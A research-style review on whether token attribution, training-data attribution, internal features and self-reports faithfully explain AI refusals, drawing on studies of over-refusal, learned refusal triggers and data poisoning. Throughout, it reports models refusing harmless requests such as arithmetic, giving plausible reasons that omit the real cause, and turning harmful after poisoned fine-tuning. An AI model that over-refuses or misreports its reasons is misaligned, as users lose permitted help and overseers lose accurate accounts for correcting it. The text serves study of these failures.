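# Which explanations give accurate reasons for AI refusals and policy judgments

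## The decisions, the four kinds of explanation and how accuracy is judged

Large language models are programs that learn from text to produce more text. Companies use them to answer questions, moderate content and carry out tasks. A model can comply with a request, which means doing what the user asked, or refuse it, and developers train models to refuse some requests. When a model refuses a harmless request, researchers call it over-refusal. A model working as an agent, with its own tools and permissions, can also escalate, which means passing the decision to a human or another authority instead of acting or refusing. For example, an agent escalates when it stops before deleting a company's customer records and asks a manager for approval.

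Compliance and refusal are not always clearly separate, because some responses open with a refusal and then supply the harmful material, while others agree to help and then don't supply it. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore gave 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and sorted the responses only by what they delivered. The models completed the whole task in 17% of cases, a recognisable part of it in 4% and none of it in 77%. Safety filters blocked nearly all the rest.

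An overseer is a person or AI system that must decide whether to accept, correct or investigate a model's decision. Overseers most obviously need a reason when the decision is wrong. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Such a selective correction depends on knowing what triggers the blocks, because loosening all of them would also have opened the barred subjects.

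Correct decisions need to be explained too. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which describes the company's published framework for model behaviour, acknowledges that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in unfamiliar situations. An overseer who knows only that last week's refusals were right has little basis for predicting next week's. And if one badly worded rule causes many bad decisions, correcting them one at a time leaves the rule in place.

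How much an overseer needs to know depends on the task. A reliable pattern may be enough to forecast the next refusal, but repairing a training set or rewriting a rule requires knowing the cause. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) value an explanation by how much it could improve a specified decision. They prove that an ideal reasoner who already has a model's input and output gains nothing from an explanation computed from those two things, so explanations can help only because real people don't extract all the information in the input. However, they cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions in which explanations brought no significant gain in decision quality.

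### Rules, judgments and shortcuts

Developers steer models partly with rules and partly by relying on the models' own judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the behaviour Anthropic wants from its models, weighs the two approaches. Clear rules make behaviour predictable, violations easy to identify and models harder to manipulate, but they give poor results in situations that nobody foresaw. Judgment adapts to such situations but is harder to predict and evaluate. Anthropic reserves absolute prohibitions for especially high-stakes behaviour. OpenAI combines hard rules, which users and developers cannot override, with adjustable defaults and with rubrics for gray areas. One rubric lists considerations for agents, such as whether an action is reversible and proportionate to the goal.

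A decision is rule-following if a single rule, applied to recognisable features of the request, is enough to settle it. An invented example is the request "How do I kill a Python process?" Python is a programming language, a process is a running program, and "kill" is the usual word for forcing one to stop. A rule that the model should answer routine programming questions settles the decision, and nothing about the user would change it.

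A multi-step judgment depends on intermediate conclusions, such as an inferred intent, a weighing of harms or the resolution of a conflict between rules. Suppose someone writes, "I'm a nurse. How much of this painkiller would be an overdose?" The model cannot check that the person is a nurse, so it has to estimate how likely that is, what harm a person at risk could do with the figure, and how much a refusal would hinder a real nurse.

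Askell and colleagues discuss a nearly identical case, and they recommend different answers to the same user message depending on the setting. If the business deploying the model has given no instructions, the model should probably share the information, perhaps with caveats. It should likely decline if the business warns of emotionally vulnerable users, and be more willing to answer if the business mentions medical teams in intensive care. A coding assistant should probably hesitate and suggest better resources.

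The account so far describes what each request calls for, but a model may decide in some other way. The evidence for this is strong enough that the type of a decision has to be measured in the model, not inferred from the request. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests. They took harmful requests from the training data and removed the harmful part, leaving the rest of the wording. For example, a request for steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to access the cabinet legally and securely. Before the safety training, a version of Llama 3 with its original safeguards removed refused 3.6% of these harmless versions. After training on harmful requests and refusals alone, it refused all of them. Even when the researchers mixed in ordinary harmless requests and gave them most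 of the weight, it refused 71%. Rewording the harmless versions to resemble the training requests less lowered that figure to 45%.

The same model also refused 96% of the problems in GSM-8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic questions, when its training mix included about 22,000 general-purpose harmless examples. It had refused none of these problems before. When Xue and colleagues replaced those examples with just 248 built from the harmless remainders, refusals on GSM-8K fell to 1%, though attacks on one benchmark of harmful requests then succeeded 8% of the time instead of 1.4%. No sensible account of harm or intent could explain refusing arithmetic. The effect may differ in size elsewhere, because these were small open models with narrow safety training and the researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) examines two similar shortcuts, trigger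 words and formatting quirks, in models that reason in writing before they answer, but again only in open models.

With a shortcut of this kind, a model handles a request that deserves judgment almost as if it were following a rule, though nobody wrote that rule. It could refuse the nurse purely because of the word "overdose". An overseer can test for this by changing the circumstances that ought to matter, such as the claimed profession and the deployment, and separately changing the wording. If the model still refuses after every change of circumstance but stops refusing when the message says "maximum safe dose", it probably wasn't weighing the circumstances. The test is needed even when the model writes out long reasoning, since signs of a refusal can appear inside a model before the reasoning is finished.

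### Four forms of explanation

Suppose a model refuses the Python question. An overseer could ask which words in the request, which training examples or which internal state mattered, or what reason the model gives. The table below shows invented answers to these questions, with the main ways of checking them in the last column.

| Form | What it identifies | Possible answer for the refused Python question | Main tests |
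|---|---|---|---|
| Token attribution | Words or word fragments that pushed the decision one way | The word "kill" has by far the highest score | Change or remove the words |
| Training-example attribution | Training examples that contributed to the behaviour | Requests about killing people, each with a refusal | Retrain without those examples |
| Internal features | Patterns in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, that correspond to something recognisable | A pattern for violent content is active | Strengthen or suppress the pattern as the model runs |
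| Self-report | The reason the model states, before or after deciding | "I can't help with causing harm" | Predict related decisions from the reason; cut written reasoning short |

All four answers could be right. Training on violent requests may have tied the word "kill" to an internal pattern for violence, which then produced both the refusal and the stated reason. Each kind of explanation identifies a different point on this causal path, so explanations that name different things do not necessarily conflict, but they do suggest different repairs. A user who knows the word can rephrase the request, and a developer who knows the training examples can change the data. The filing-cabinet experiments by Xue and colleagues provide evidence about three of the four points. The wording of a request predicted refusal, the training data supplied that wording, and harmless requests that a model refused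 were closer to the triggers in its internal representations than those it answered. The last finding is a correlation, since the researchers did not alter the internal states to see whether the refusals would stop.

Self-reports differ from the other kinds of explanation because a model can give any reason, or none. Of the refusals that Li and colleagues collected, 70% cited ethical reasons, such as the request being harmful or illegal, and 23% gave no reason. Only 6% cited the model's own rules or policies, and 1% claimed inability. Training seems to affect whether models give a reason and which one they give. GPT-4o, an older model, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92%. These figures count what models wrote and don't show whether an ethical consideration, a policy or a single word caused any given refusal.

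The forms also differ in who can use them. Almost anyone can read a self-report. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plausible to Actionable* that highlighted words are fairly easy to read but take a lot of computation to produce for the largest models, and that studying internal mechanisms requires advanced expertise. The forms are harder to compare on accuracy, because no study appears to have tested all four on both kinds of decision in one model. Any accuracy ranking therefore has to combine experiments on different models and rests partly on inference.

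### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what caused the model's decision. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, if a model refuses a programmer's request and explains, "I refused because your message contained the word 'kill'", that sounds foolish as a defence of the refusal but might be exactly true.

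An explanation is more worrying when it gives a sensible reason but leaves out the cause. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) looked for such omissions in three models from 2024 and earlier. One of their questions describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements, and the rich man checks the oven temperature. The question then asks who is generally incompetent. The models almost always declined to choose, and the explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o cited the ambiguity of the question. But when the researchers deleted the information about wealth, both of those models frequently picked the man who had asked for help, although the question was no less ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had taught the models to hold back when a question mentions social identity, a possible cause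 that the explanations did not mention.

Their measure of faithfulness makes the comparison exact. For each concept in a question, such as wealth or the task each man was doing, they compute two quantities:

- The causal effect is the average change in the model's distribution of answers when the concept changes and everything else stays the same. They measure the change by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another.
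- The explanation-implied effect is the share of the model's explanations that present the concept as an influence.

Faithfulness is the correlation, across all the concepts in the question, between a concept's causal effect and how often the explanations cite it. It is 1 when citations rise in step with influence, and negative when the explanations tend to cite the less influential concepts. For GPT-4o on the bake-sale question, wealth had a causal effect of 0.64, but none of the explanations gave it as a reason. All of them cited the men's tasks, which had an effect of 0.03. The score was −0.34, with a 90% interval from −0.92 to 0.28. It is imprecise because one question has so few concepts, so the change in the answers when wealth was removed is better evidence.

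Plausible explanations of this sort can make a model's errors harder to catch. Herrewijnen and colleagues review studies in which people often found a model's explanation persuasive even though the model's answer was wrong. Asking people whether an explanation seems right therefore measures little besides plausibility.

Faithfulness cannot be observed directly, so researchers use experiments as proxies for it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the proxies used across the field rest on different assumptions, may capture different aspects of faithfulness, and can lead to conclusions that vary by task and model. The most common method is to change the input, but Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that it suits language models at all. The same prompt can yield different answers on different runs, and a missing comma can change the answer. A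 model may also keep its answer after the supposedly decisive words are removed, because it falls back on what it learned in training. In studies of refusals, unnatural edited text can itself provoke a refusal. Repeated runs and natural-sounding edits reduce these problems but do not eliminate them. Retraining the model or changing its activations avoids awkward wording but alters the model, so the experimenter has to consider whether the altered model still decides as the original did.

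### Predicting the next decision

Another approach asks whether an explanation is any use for forecasting. Simulatability is how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned the idea into a score. In their experiments a model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the question and the answer, along with a new question that differs in at most two details, and predicts how the first model will answer it. The predictor does this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

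NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 9 percentage points out of a possible 30, and the NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30. The explanations have removed 30% of the predictor's errors. The gain is divided by the possible gain because the same 9 points would be a much larger improvement starting from 90%, where they would give an NSG of 0.90. A score of 1 means that the explanations made prediction perfect, 0 means that they added nothing, and a negative score means that they misled the predictor. A score below 1 isn't always due to the explanations, because some models answer the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues calculated that for one such model, Qwen3-32B, a predictor who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would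 still score only 0.78.

The test can expose a false principle. GPT-5.2 was given a dilemma in which staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men. Anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would stay on course again.

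A good score is weaker evidence about an explanation's accuracy than a bad one. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanations with ones written by other models that had given the same answer, and the NSG fell only slightly, from between 0.30 and 0.36 to between 0.28 and 0.33. The small drop is evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack, but most of the benefit remained when the explanations came from models with no access to the deciding model's internal workings.

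An explanation can therefore raise simulatability without naming a cause of the decision. Suppose the model refuses the nurse because her request contains the word "overdose", but explains that it cannot verify her profession. If the related requests in the test also contain that word and come from people whose professions can't be verified, an observer who believes the explanation will correctly predict that the model refuses them. The error would show only if another nurse whose profession couldn't be verified asked for the maximum safe dose, without using the word "overdose", and the model answered.

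## Token attribution tested by changing the words of a request

Token attribution scores each word of a request by how much it pushed the model towards or away from refusing, so an overseer can easily check the scores by changing the highest-scoring word and sending the request again. The method needs a single number to explain, but a refusal is a piece of text, so researchers can use the probability that the model refuses, or how much likelier the model is to begin with a word such as "Sorry" than with one such as "Okay".

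### Ablation, Shapley values and integrated gradients

Suppose the Python question has only two parts, "kill" and "Python process", and that a model refuses with these invented probabilities:

| Parts of the request present | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 |
| "kill" only | 0.70 |
| "Python process" only | 0.02 |
| Both | 0.10 |

Feature ablation removes or masks one part of the request at a time and records the change in the probability of refusal. Removing "kill" lowers the probability from 0.10 to 0.02, so "kill" scores +0.08. Removing "Python process" raises it from 0.10 to 0.70, so "Python process" scores −0.60. The method needs only one extra run per word, but it tests each word only with the rest of the request unchanged. If two words in a request would each cause a refusal alone, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero.

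Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. The calculation starts from an empty request and adds the parts one at a time, in every possible order. A part's score is the average change in probability from adding it.

- If "kill" comes first, it raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.70, a change of +0.65. "Python process" then lowers it to 0.10, a change of −0.60.
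- If "Python process" comes first, it lowers the probability from 0.05 to 0.02, a change of −0.03. "Kill" then raises it to 0.10, a change of +0.08.

The score for "kill" is therefore (0.65 + 0.08) / 2 = +0.365, and the score for "Python process" is (−0.60 − 0.03) / 2 = −0.315. Together they make 0.05, which is exactly the difference between the full request and the empty one. For a request with n parts, the score of part i is

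φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over every set of the other parts, v(S) is the probability of refusal when only the parts in S are present, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before part i. A 20-word request has more than a million combinations of words, so SHAP, the best-known implementation, estimates the values instead of evaluating every combination.

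Integrated gradients works on the numbers that represent each token inside the model. It starts from a baseline, such as a row of blank tokens, and moves those numbers in small steps towards the real request. At each step it computes the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when one of the numbers changes slightly. Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, give the formula as

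IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

where x is the request, x′ the baseline, F the output to explain, and α the fraction of the way travelled. In the invented example, let a and b be how far "kill" and "Python process" have moved from absent (0) to present (1). The simplest smooth function that fits the table is F = 0.05 + 0.65a − 0.03b − 0.57ab. As both parts move in together, the gradient for "kill" falls steadily from 0.65 to 0.08 and averages 0.365, while the gradient for "Python process" goes from −0.03 to −0.60 and averages −0.315. The scores match the Shapley values here because the function is so simple. In a real model they generally differ. Integrated gradients also requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for closed models.

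Both sets of scores hide the most important fact in the table, which is that "kill" adds 65 points to the probability of refusal on its own but only 8 next to "Python process". This 57-point difference is an interaction between the two parts, which together make the request harmless. A list with one score per word cannot show that interaction. A second invented model refuses with probability 0.40 when neither part is present, 0.765 for "kill" alone, 0.085 for "Python process" alone and 0.45 for both. In that model, "kill" always adds 36.5 points and "Python process" always subtracts 31.5. Its Shapley values are identical to those of the first model, yet it refuses 45% of requests containing both parts because it never uses one part to interpret the other.

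### Agreement with labelled trigger words

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compared all three methods on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Its benchmark, XSB, has 340 harmless and 240 harmful prompts. The harmless prompts contain risky-looking language, such as "strangling" in a question about a tangled mess of Christmas lights. Every prompt has labels for the words that may cause a refusal. SHAP matched the labelled words with an accuracy of 0.82, integrated gradients with 0.76 and ablation with 0.71.

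These figures measure plausibility, meaning agreement with labels that mark which words looked likely to cause a refusal. In this model the labelled words usually didn't cause one, since Llama-3.1-8B answered 91.6% of the harmless prompts that contained them. Ranking the methods by faithfulness might even reverse the order. Ablation agreed least with the labels, but it is the only one of the three methods whose score is, by definition, the effect of removing a word from the actual request. Where ablation and a label disagree, the label may be wrong, or the masked prompt may have been so odd that the model reacted to the gap.

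Direct evidence shows that intuition about such words can fail. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) appended 24 words that they expected to reassure a model to requests. The words came from classes such as educational, professional and fictional contexts. No class lowered refusals, and words suggesting containment raised them. The researchers then scored about 71,600 words by how each one shifted an internal signal linked to refusal in Qwen3.5-4B, another small open model. The most reassuring words described style. Few annotators would have labelled "poetic" as relevant, but appending it to harmless requests that the model tended to refuse cut refusals by 45 percentage points compared with a neutral word.

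### Replacing the highest-scoring word

If changing a word flagged by an attribution also changes the refusal, that is evidence that the word helped cause it. Yuan and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the effect of words that SHAP had flagged. They had a language model rephrase the request to avoid the words, instructed the tested model to ignore them, or reduced their influence inside the model. On harmless prompts, rephrasing worked best, raising Llama-3.1-8B's compliance from 91.6% to 98.7%, while the instruction to ignore the words raised it least, to 93.0%. Compliance with harmful prompts also rose, though only from 68.5% to 70.0% with rephrasing. In the older Llama-2-13B, reducing the words' internal influence raised compliance with harmful prompts from 28.5% to 44.0%.

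However, Yuan and colleagues did not rephrase prompts to avoid words that SHAP scored low. Rewriting a prompt may make it easier to answer regardless of which words change, so the gains don't establish that SHAP found the cause.

Zhang and colleagues took harmless requests that eight open models refused and found one influential word in each by deleting each word in turn and recording the drop in the internal signal. They then replaced that word with a synonym that had no association with harm and sampled ten responses to each version. Refusals fell by 3 points in Llama-3.2-3B and 28 points in Qwen3.5-4B, with the other six models in between. As a control, they also replaced a word with little influence, which changed refusals by at most 2 points. This is the best evidence that word-level attribution can identify a real cause of over-refusal.

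The effect shrinks when the test counts only rewritten requests that still ask for the same thing. A separate model judged that 61% of them did. Among those, replacing the influential word cut refusals by 2 to 16 points, against 1 to 4 for the control, so in some models the two effects were hard to tell apart. In a related run with a larger effect, Qwen3.5-4B still refused about 65% of the time after the replacement, down from 93%, so the word with the greatest measured influence accounted for less than a third of its refusals. Sometimes the influential unit was a phrase such as "what steps" or "without getting caught". Deleting it lowered refusals by up to 50 points but also changed what the user was asking for.

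Some published examples look much clearer. In *EVOREFUSE*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B for a recipe for "a dangerous cake that could explode with flavor". The model refused, and the gradients were largest at "dangerous" and "explode". When the researchers replaced those words with "bold" and "burst", the model complied. It also refused to explain how to "bomb" a school test but not how to "fail" one. The researchers selected these examples, wrote the replacements by hand, and used a system prompt that encouraged refusals. They don't report how often such replacements worked. The requests came from an automated search that routinely inserted sensitive words and kept the requests the model refused most confidently, which partly explains why sensitive words dominate the collection.

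Pu and colleagues instead used attribution to generate new prompts. For each of 25 models, they trained a small classifier to imitate the model's refusals, used integrated gradients to find the three highest-scoring tokens in each prompt, and had a language model write new harmless prompts containing them. They collected 450,000 prompts, including 30,000 that at least five models refused. Some triggers recurred within model families. Qwen and Gemma models, for example, often reacted to "sneak" and to "ians", a fragment that ends words such as "Italians". But the scores describe the classifier, which could reproduce a model's refusals while relying on different words. Pu and colleagues also divided each score by the word's frequency in English, which favours rare words, and they did not test prompts built around low-scoring tokens. Their collection can help researchers find refusals to investigate,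 but it doesn't show what caused any one of them.

### Triggers learned in training

Harmless-looking words can cause a refusal. In experiments by Xue and colleagues, models trained on harmful requests came to refuse the harmless parts of those requests. For example, one request asked for help creating a fake testimonial video, and its harmless parts included "create a video" and even "Can you help me". An attribution that gave "Can you help me" the highest score might be correct after this kind of training, even though it would look wrong to most overseers and score badly against labels like those in XSB.

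The trigger can also be broader than any particular word. When Xue and colleagues reworded the harmless remainders, the loosest version of the filing-cabinet request asked only how to obtain documents safely from an office environment. The version of Llama 3 trained on refusals alone still refused 96% of these loosest rewrites. Llama 2, trained by a related method, refused 62% of them, down from 95% of the original remainders. A swap test that replaces one word with a synonym could easily leave such a trigger intact, and the overseer would wrongly conclude that wording played no part.

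The surest way to know whether wording caused a refusal is to train a model to refuse when a request contains a chosen word. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests, each with a response explaining the danger. They added a stock refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help", only to the responses to the roughly 51 requests that contained a chosen keyword. They then tested the model on 50 harmless questions for each of five keywords. When the chosen keyword was "shoot", compliance with harmless "shoot" questions fell from 88% to 72%, while compliance with "kill" questions hardly changed. Each of the other keywords, when chosen, lowered compliance with its own questions by 6 to 24 percentage points, though the 6-point drop, for "kill", amounts to three questions. Compliance with "money" questions fell from 60% to 42% or less whichever keyword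 was chosen, so part of the effect was not specific to the keyword.

These models would be an ideal test of attribution, since a good method should recover a planted keyword, but Kim and Kim applied it to two other models. One was trained with stock refusals in every safety response and the other with explanations only. They blanked out one token at a time to find which mattered most. In the model trained with stock refusals, these were risky words in 61% of 79 harmless prompts and meaningless tokens in another 30%. In the model trained only on explanations, they were meaningful parts of the request in 99%. This difference fits the models' behaviour, since the first complied with 39% of a set of harmless but risky-sounding prompts and the second with 71%. But the researchers measured each token's effect on the model's certainty about its first word, and a token can make a model more certain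 of an answer without changing which answer it gives.

When a refusal seems to be triggered by particular words, token attribution is a good way to narrow the request to a few likely ones. An overseer can then test those words with natural synonyms, a control word and repeated runs. The attribution score should not count as an explanation until that test succeeds.

### Models that reason before answering

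Attribution is harder to interpret when a model writes out its reasoning first. In *FIRST TOKEN MATTERS*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used integrated gradients to score the input tokens of harmful requests, both in reasoning models and in ordinary instruction-following models from the same families. They sorted the tokens into harmful ones, such as "bomb", and structural ones, such as "Write" and line breaks. The highest structural score averaged 3.3 to 3.5 times the highest harmful score in the reasoning models, and 1.9 to 2.2 times in the ordinary ones.

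The scores explain only why a response begins with "Okay" rather than "Sorry". Reasoning models nearly always began with a word like "Okay", even when they went on to refuse, so the scores do not show that these models ignore harmful words. The ratio was 3.3 when they eventually refused and 3.5 when they produced harmful output, so it hardly distinguishes the two decisions. The comparison between model types is also uneven. Yang and colleagues scored each token's push towards "Okay" for reasoning models and towards "Sorry" for ordinary models, and a harmful word would naturally score higher on the second measure.

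To explain the eventual refusal, an attribution would have to start from the point where the model commits to refusing, which may be hundreds of words into its reasoning. By then that reasoning is part of the input, and the attribution would probably assign much of the credit to sentences such as "this could hurt someone". Changing the words of the request cannot show whether those sentences caused the refusal or merely accompanied it.

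### Judgments that depend on context

Word scores are weakest when the meaning of a word depends on the rest of the request. Zhang and colleagues compared harmless and harmful prompts from an established test set and found that "kill" was the most influential word in both groups. Yet in every model, a randomly chosen harmful prompt had at least a 94% chance of scoring higher on their internal signal than a randomly chosen harmless one. The models were using the surrounding words to interpret "kill", but an overseer who saw only the top-ranked word would get the same explanation for both groups.

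The same study gave each word in the vocabulary a single score, but the difference between the old and new words' scores barely correlated with how much a replacement reduced refusals (−0.05 to 0.16). The change in the internal signal that the replacement caused within its own prompt correlated much more strongly (0.31 to 0.80). Even a carefully measured list of forbidden words is therefore a poor substitute for testing the request itself.

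In longer conversations, the words that make a request acceptable may be outside the request itself. Yuan and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios, each with 20 prompts that are safe within that scenario. In one, a student of German asks for translations, and the first sentence to translate is a question about buying weapons on the dark web. DeepSeek-R1, the most compliant of four models, fully answered 70% of the prompts in the first five turns but 56% over all twenty. The researchers tested attribution only on single prompts, so it is unknown whether any of the three methods would assign enough weight to the German lesson.

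Measuring interactions directly would help. For the nurse's question, that means changing her stated profession and the word "overdose" together as well as separately. If stating the profession lowers refusals only when the word "overdose" is present, the model is using one to interpret the other. A request of 20 words has 190 pairs, before counting larger groups, so someone has to decide in advance which circumstances to test. The results still might not reveal the model's reason, because a model that treats the nurse's claim as true could produce the same pattern of refusals as one that treats it as doubtful but judges the information low-risk.

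## Training-example attribution tested by retraining

The most direct way to measure how much a training example contributed to a behaviour, such as refusing questions about overdoses, is to retrain the model without that example and compare the two models. Doing this for every example in a set of a million is impractical, and random variation between training runs would hide most of the effects anyway. Researchers therefore estimate the effects and check some of the estimates by retraining.

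### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more. It combines three quantities:

- The gradient of the example's loss shows which way the example pulls the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss measures the model's error on the example.
- The curvature of the total loss shows how strongly all the examples together resist a movement in that direction.
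- The gradient of the behaviour shows how much such a movement would change the behaviour.

The formula is

Influence(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

where z is the example, θ the parameters, L the loss on the example, H the curvature of the total loss, and f a number that represents the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a refusal. A positive score predicts that giving the example more weight would strengthen the behaviour and that removing it would weaken the behaviour.

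Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, its tendency to refuse one kind of request. It is trained on four examples with targets y of 1, 1, 0 and 0, where 1 means refuse and 0 means comply, and the loss on each is ½(θ − y)². Training sets θ to the average target, 0.5. Retraining without one of the refusals sets θ to 0.333, the average of the other three targets, so the true effect of removing that example is −0.167.

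Estimating this effect without retraining starts with the gradient of the refusal's loss, which is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Each of the four examples adds 1 to the curvature, for a total of 4. The behaviour is the parameter itself, so its gradient is 1. The influence is therefore −1 × ¼ × (−0.5) = 0.125, and the predicted effect of removal is −0.125. This estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of all four examples, though only three remain after removal. With 1,000 examples, evenly split, the error would be only 0.1%. Errors are larger for language models because their loss has a far more complicated shape, training usually stops before reaching a minimum, and the full curvature matrix is too large to compute.

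Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, checked such estimates on GPT2-small, an old model with 124 million parameters. They trained it on 1,024 passages of text, then retrained it without each of 50 passages in turn. They repeated this with 50 random seeds, for a total of 2,550 training runs. The estimates from LoRIF, their own approximation, had an average correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects, compared with 0.36 for an earlier method called LoGRA. The test measured effects on how well the model predicted other passages, so it provides no direct evidence about refusals. It does show that the estimates rank examples only roughly, even for a tiny training set and with most of the random variation averaged out.

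### Gradient and representation similarity

Gradient similarity ignores curvature. An example scores highly if training on it would move the parameters in the same direction as training on the behaviour. Leaving out the curvature would not change the ranking in the one-parameter model, because the curvature divides every score by 4. In a real model the curvature differs between directions, so the ranking can change. When Li and colleagues retrained GPT2-small on random subsets of a larger training set, LoGRA's predictions had a correlation of 0.31 with the results, compared with 0.06 for a similar method without curvature.

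Representation-based methods compare the activations a model computes for a training example with those it computes for a request. They are fast and find examples on similar subjects, but they don't estimate how an example changed the model, and relevance to the request is a poor guide to that influence. On OLMo-3-7B, an AI judge rated the examples chosen by a representation-based method as more relevant than LoGRA's (2.83 versus 2.49 out of 5). But when the researchers trained the model for one more step on each method's choices, LoGRA's raised the probability of the response under study nearly four times as much.

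### Finding harmful examples in training data

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces RepT, a method that uses both representations and gradients. For each example, RepT joins the model's activations at the end of the prompt to a gradient that shows how the activations at the start of the response would have to change to make that response more likely. It then ranks training examples by how closely this combination matches the one for the response under study.

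The researchers mixed 250 harmful examples with 4,750 clean ones and fine-tuned three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the mixture. These models responded harmfully to at least 99% of new harmful prompts, compared with 0.5% to 11% for models trained only on clean data. When the attribution method RepT ranked the training examples for these prompts, 97% to 99% of its top 250 were harmful examples. The figure was 24% to 29% for the best gradient-similarity method and would be 5% for random selection.

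As a group, the planted examples clearly caused the harmful responses, because models trained without them rarely responded that way. However, recovering the group does not show which examples mattered most. A method could also recover the group by matching similar harmful requests, without measuring any effect on the model.

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations, then added 66 to 121 examples of a model refusing harmful requests. The refusals made resemblance misleading, because an unsafe example and a refusal can contain nearly the same request but teach opposite behaviours. The table gives average detection scores, where 1 means that a method ranked every unsafe example above all the others. The attribution scores are for Llama-3.1-8B.

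| Method | Without added refusals | With added refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| LESS (gradient similarity) | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Llama Guard (classifier) | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| WildGuard (classifier) | 0.83 | 0.82 |

The two classifiers judge only the text, without using the model under study, but the added refusals hardly affected them. RepT's clean examples were general instructions, so its test was closer to the easier condition. RepT might do better than plain representation similarity in the harder condition because it uses the response as well as the request. For an overseer who only wants to remove openly harmful material, an ordinary classifier looks more dependable.

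### Removing and rewriting influential examples

Detection scores and retraining can favour different methods. Using data without the added refusals, Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples that each method ranked highest and retrained three models on each of three datasets. Removing the examples ranked highest by LESS gave the lowest rate of severely harmful responses in all nine cases. For Llama-3.1-8B on one dataset, the rate fell from 40.7% to 22.7% with LESS and to 27.3% with WildGuard, although WildGuard was the better detector.

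These results are noisy. The same model trained with no unsafe examples had a rate of 32.0%, higher than when only 30 examples were removed. In one of the nine cases, removing the examples LESS chose led to a higher rate than removing nothing. The comparison also lacks a control with 30 randomly chosen examples removed.

Influence functions do worse when the test includes a control with random examples. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) ranked OLMo2-7B's fine-tuning examples by their estimated influence on refusals of harmful requests. In separate runs, they deleted the top-ranked 2.5%, counted them twice, or kept the requests and rewrote the responses, retraining the model each time. They repeated these runs with random examples. The unmodified model scored 0.792 for safety on one set of harmful prompts.

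| Change | Score, top-ranked examples | Score, random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Count twice | 0.779 | 0.793 |
| Rewrite as refusals | 0.880 | 0.795 |
| Rewrite as compliance | 0.334 | 0.346 |

Deleting random examples lowered the model's safety score more than deleting the top-ranked ones, and counting the top-ranked ones twice did not raise it. This suggests that the top-ranked examples were not essential to the model's refusals. One likely reason is that the remaining examples could have taught the same behaviour. In that case, an example can contribute to a refusal even though the model would still refuse if trained without it.

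Rewriting the top-ranked responses as refusals had a much larger effect than rewriting random ones, so the ranking identified examples that are effective to edit. It doesn't show that those examples caused the model's original behaviour, because the rewritten responses teach something new. Rewriting responses as compliance damaged safety almost equally on these prompts whether the examples were top-ranked or random. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the score fell from 0.841 to 0.416 with top-ranked examples and to 0.631 with random ones.

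Rewriting the examples as refusals improved safety but lowered the score on XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal, from 0.516 to 0.252. Rewriting random examples left the score at 0.504. Luo and colleagues interpret the drop as a substantial risk of over-refusal. However, the score on another set of harmless prompts rose from 0.644 to 0.764, and rewriting the same examples as compliance also lowered the XSTest score to 0.252.

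### Harmless-looking examples

Some training examples weaken a model's safety without containing anything harmful, so a classifier that reads only the text is likely to miss them. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) searched for such examples with SimpleLoRIF, a version of LoRIF that leaves out the curvature and uses only the last four blocks of the network. The method processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight high-end chips.

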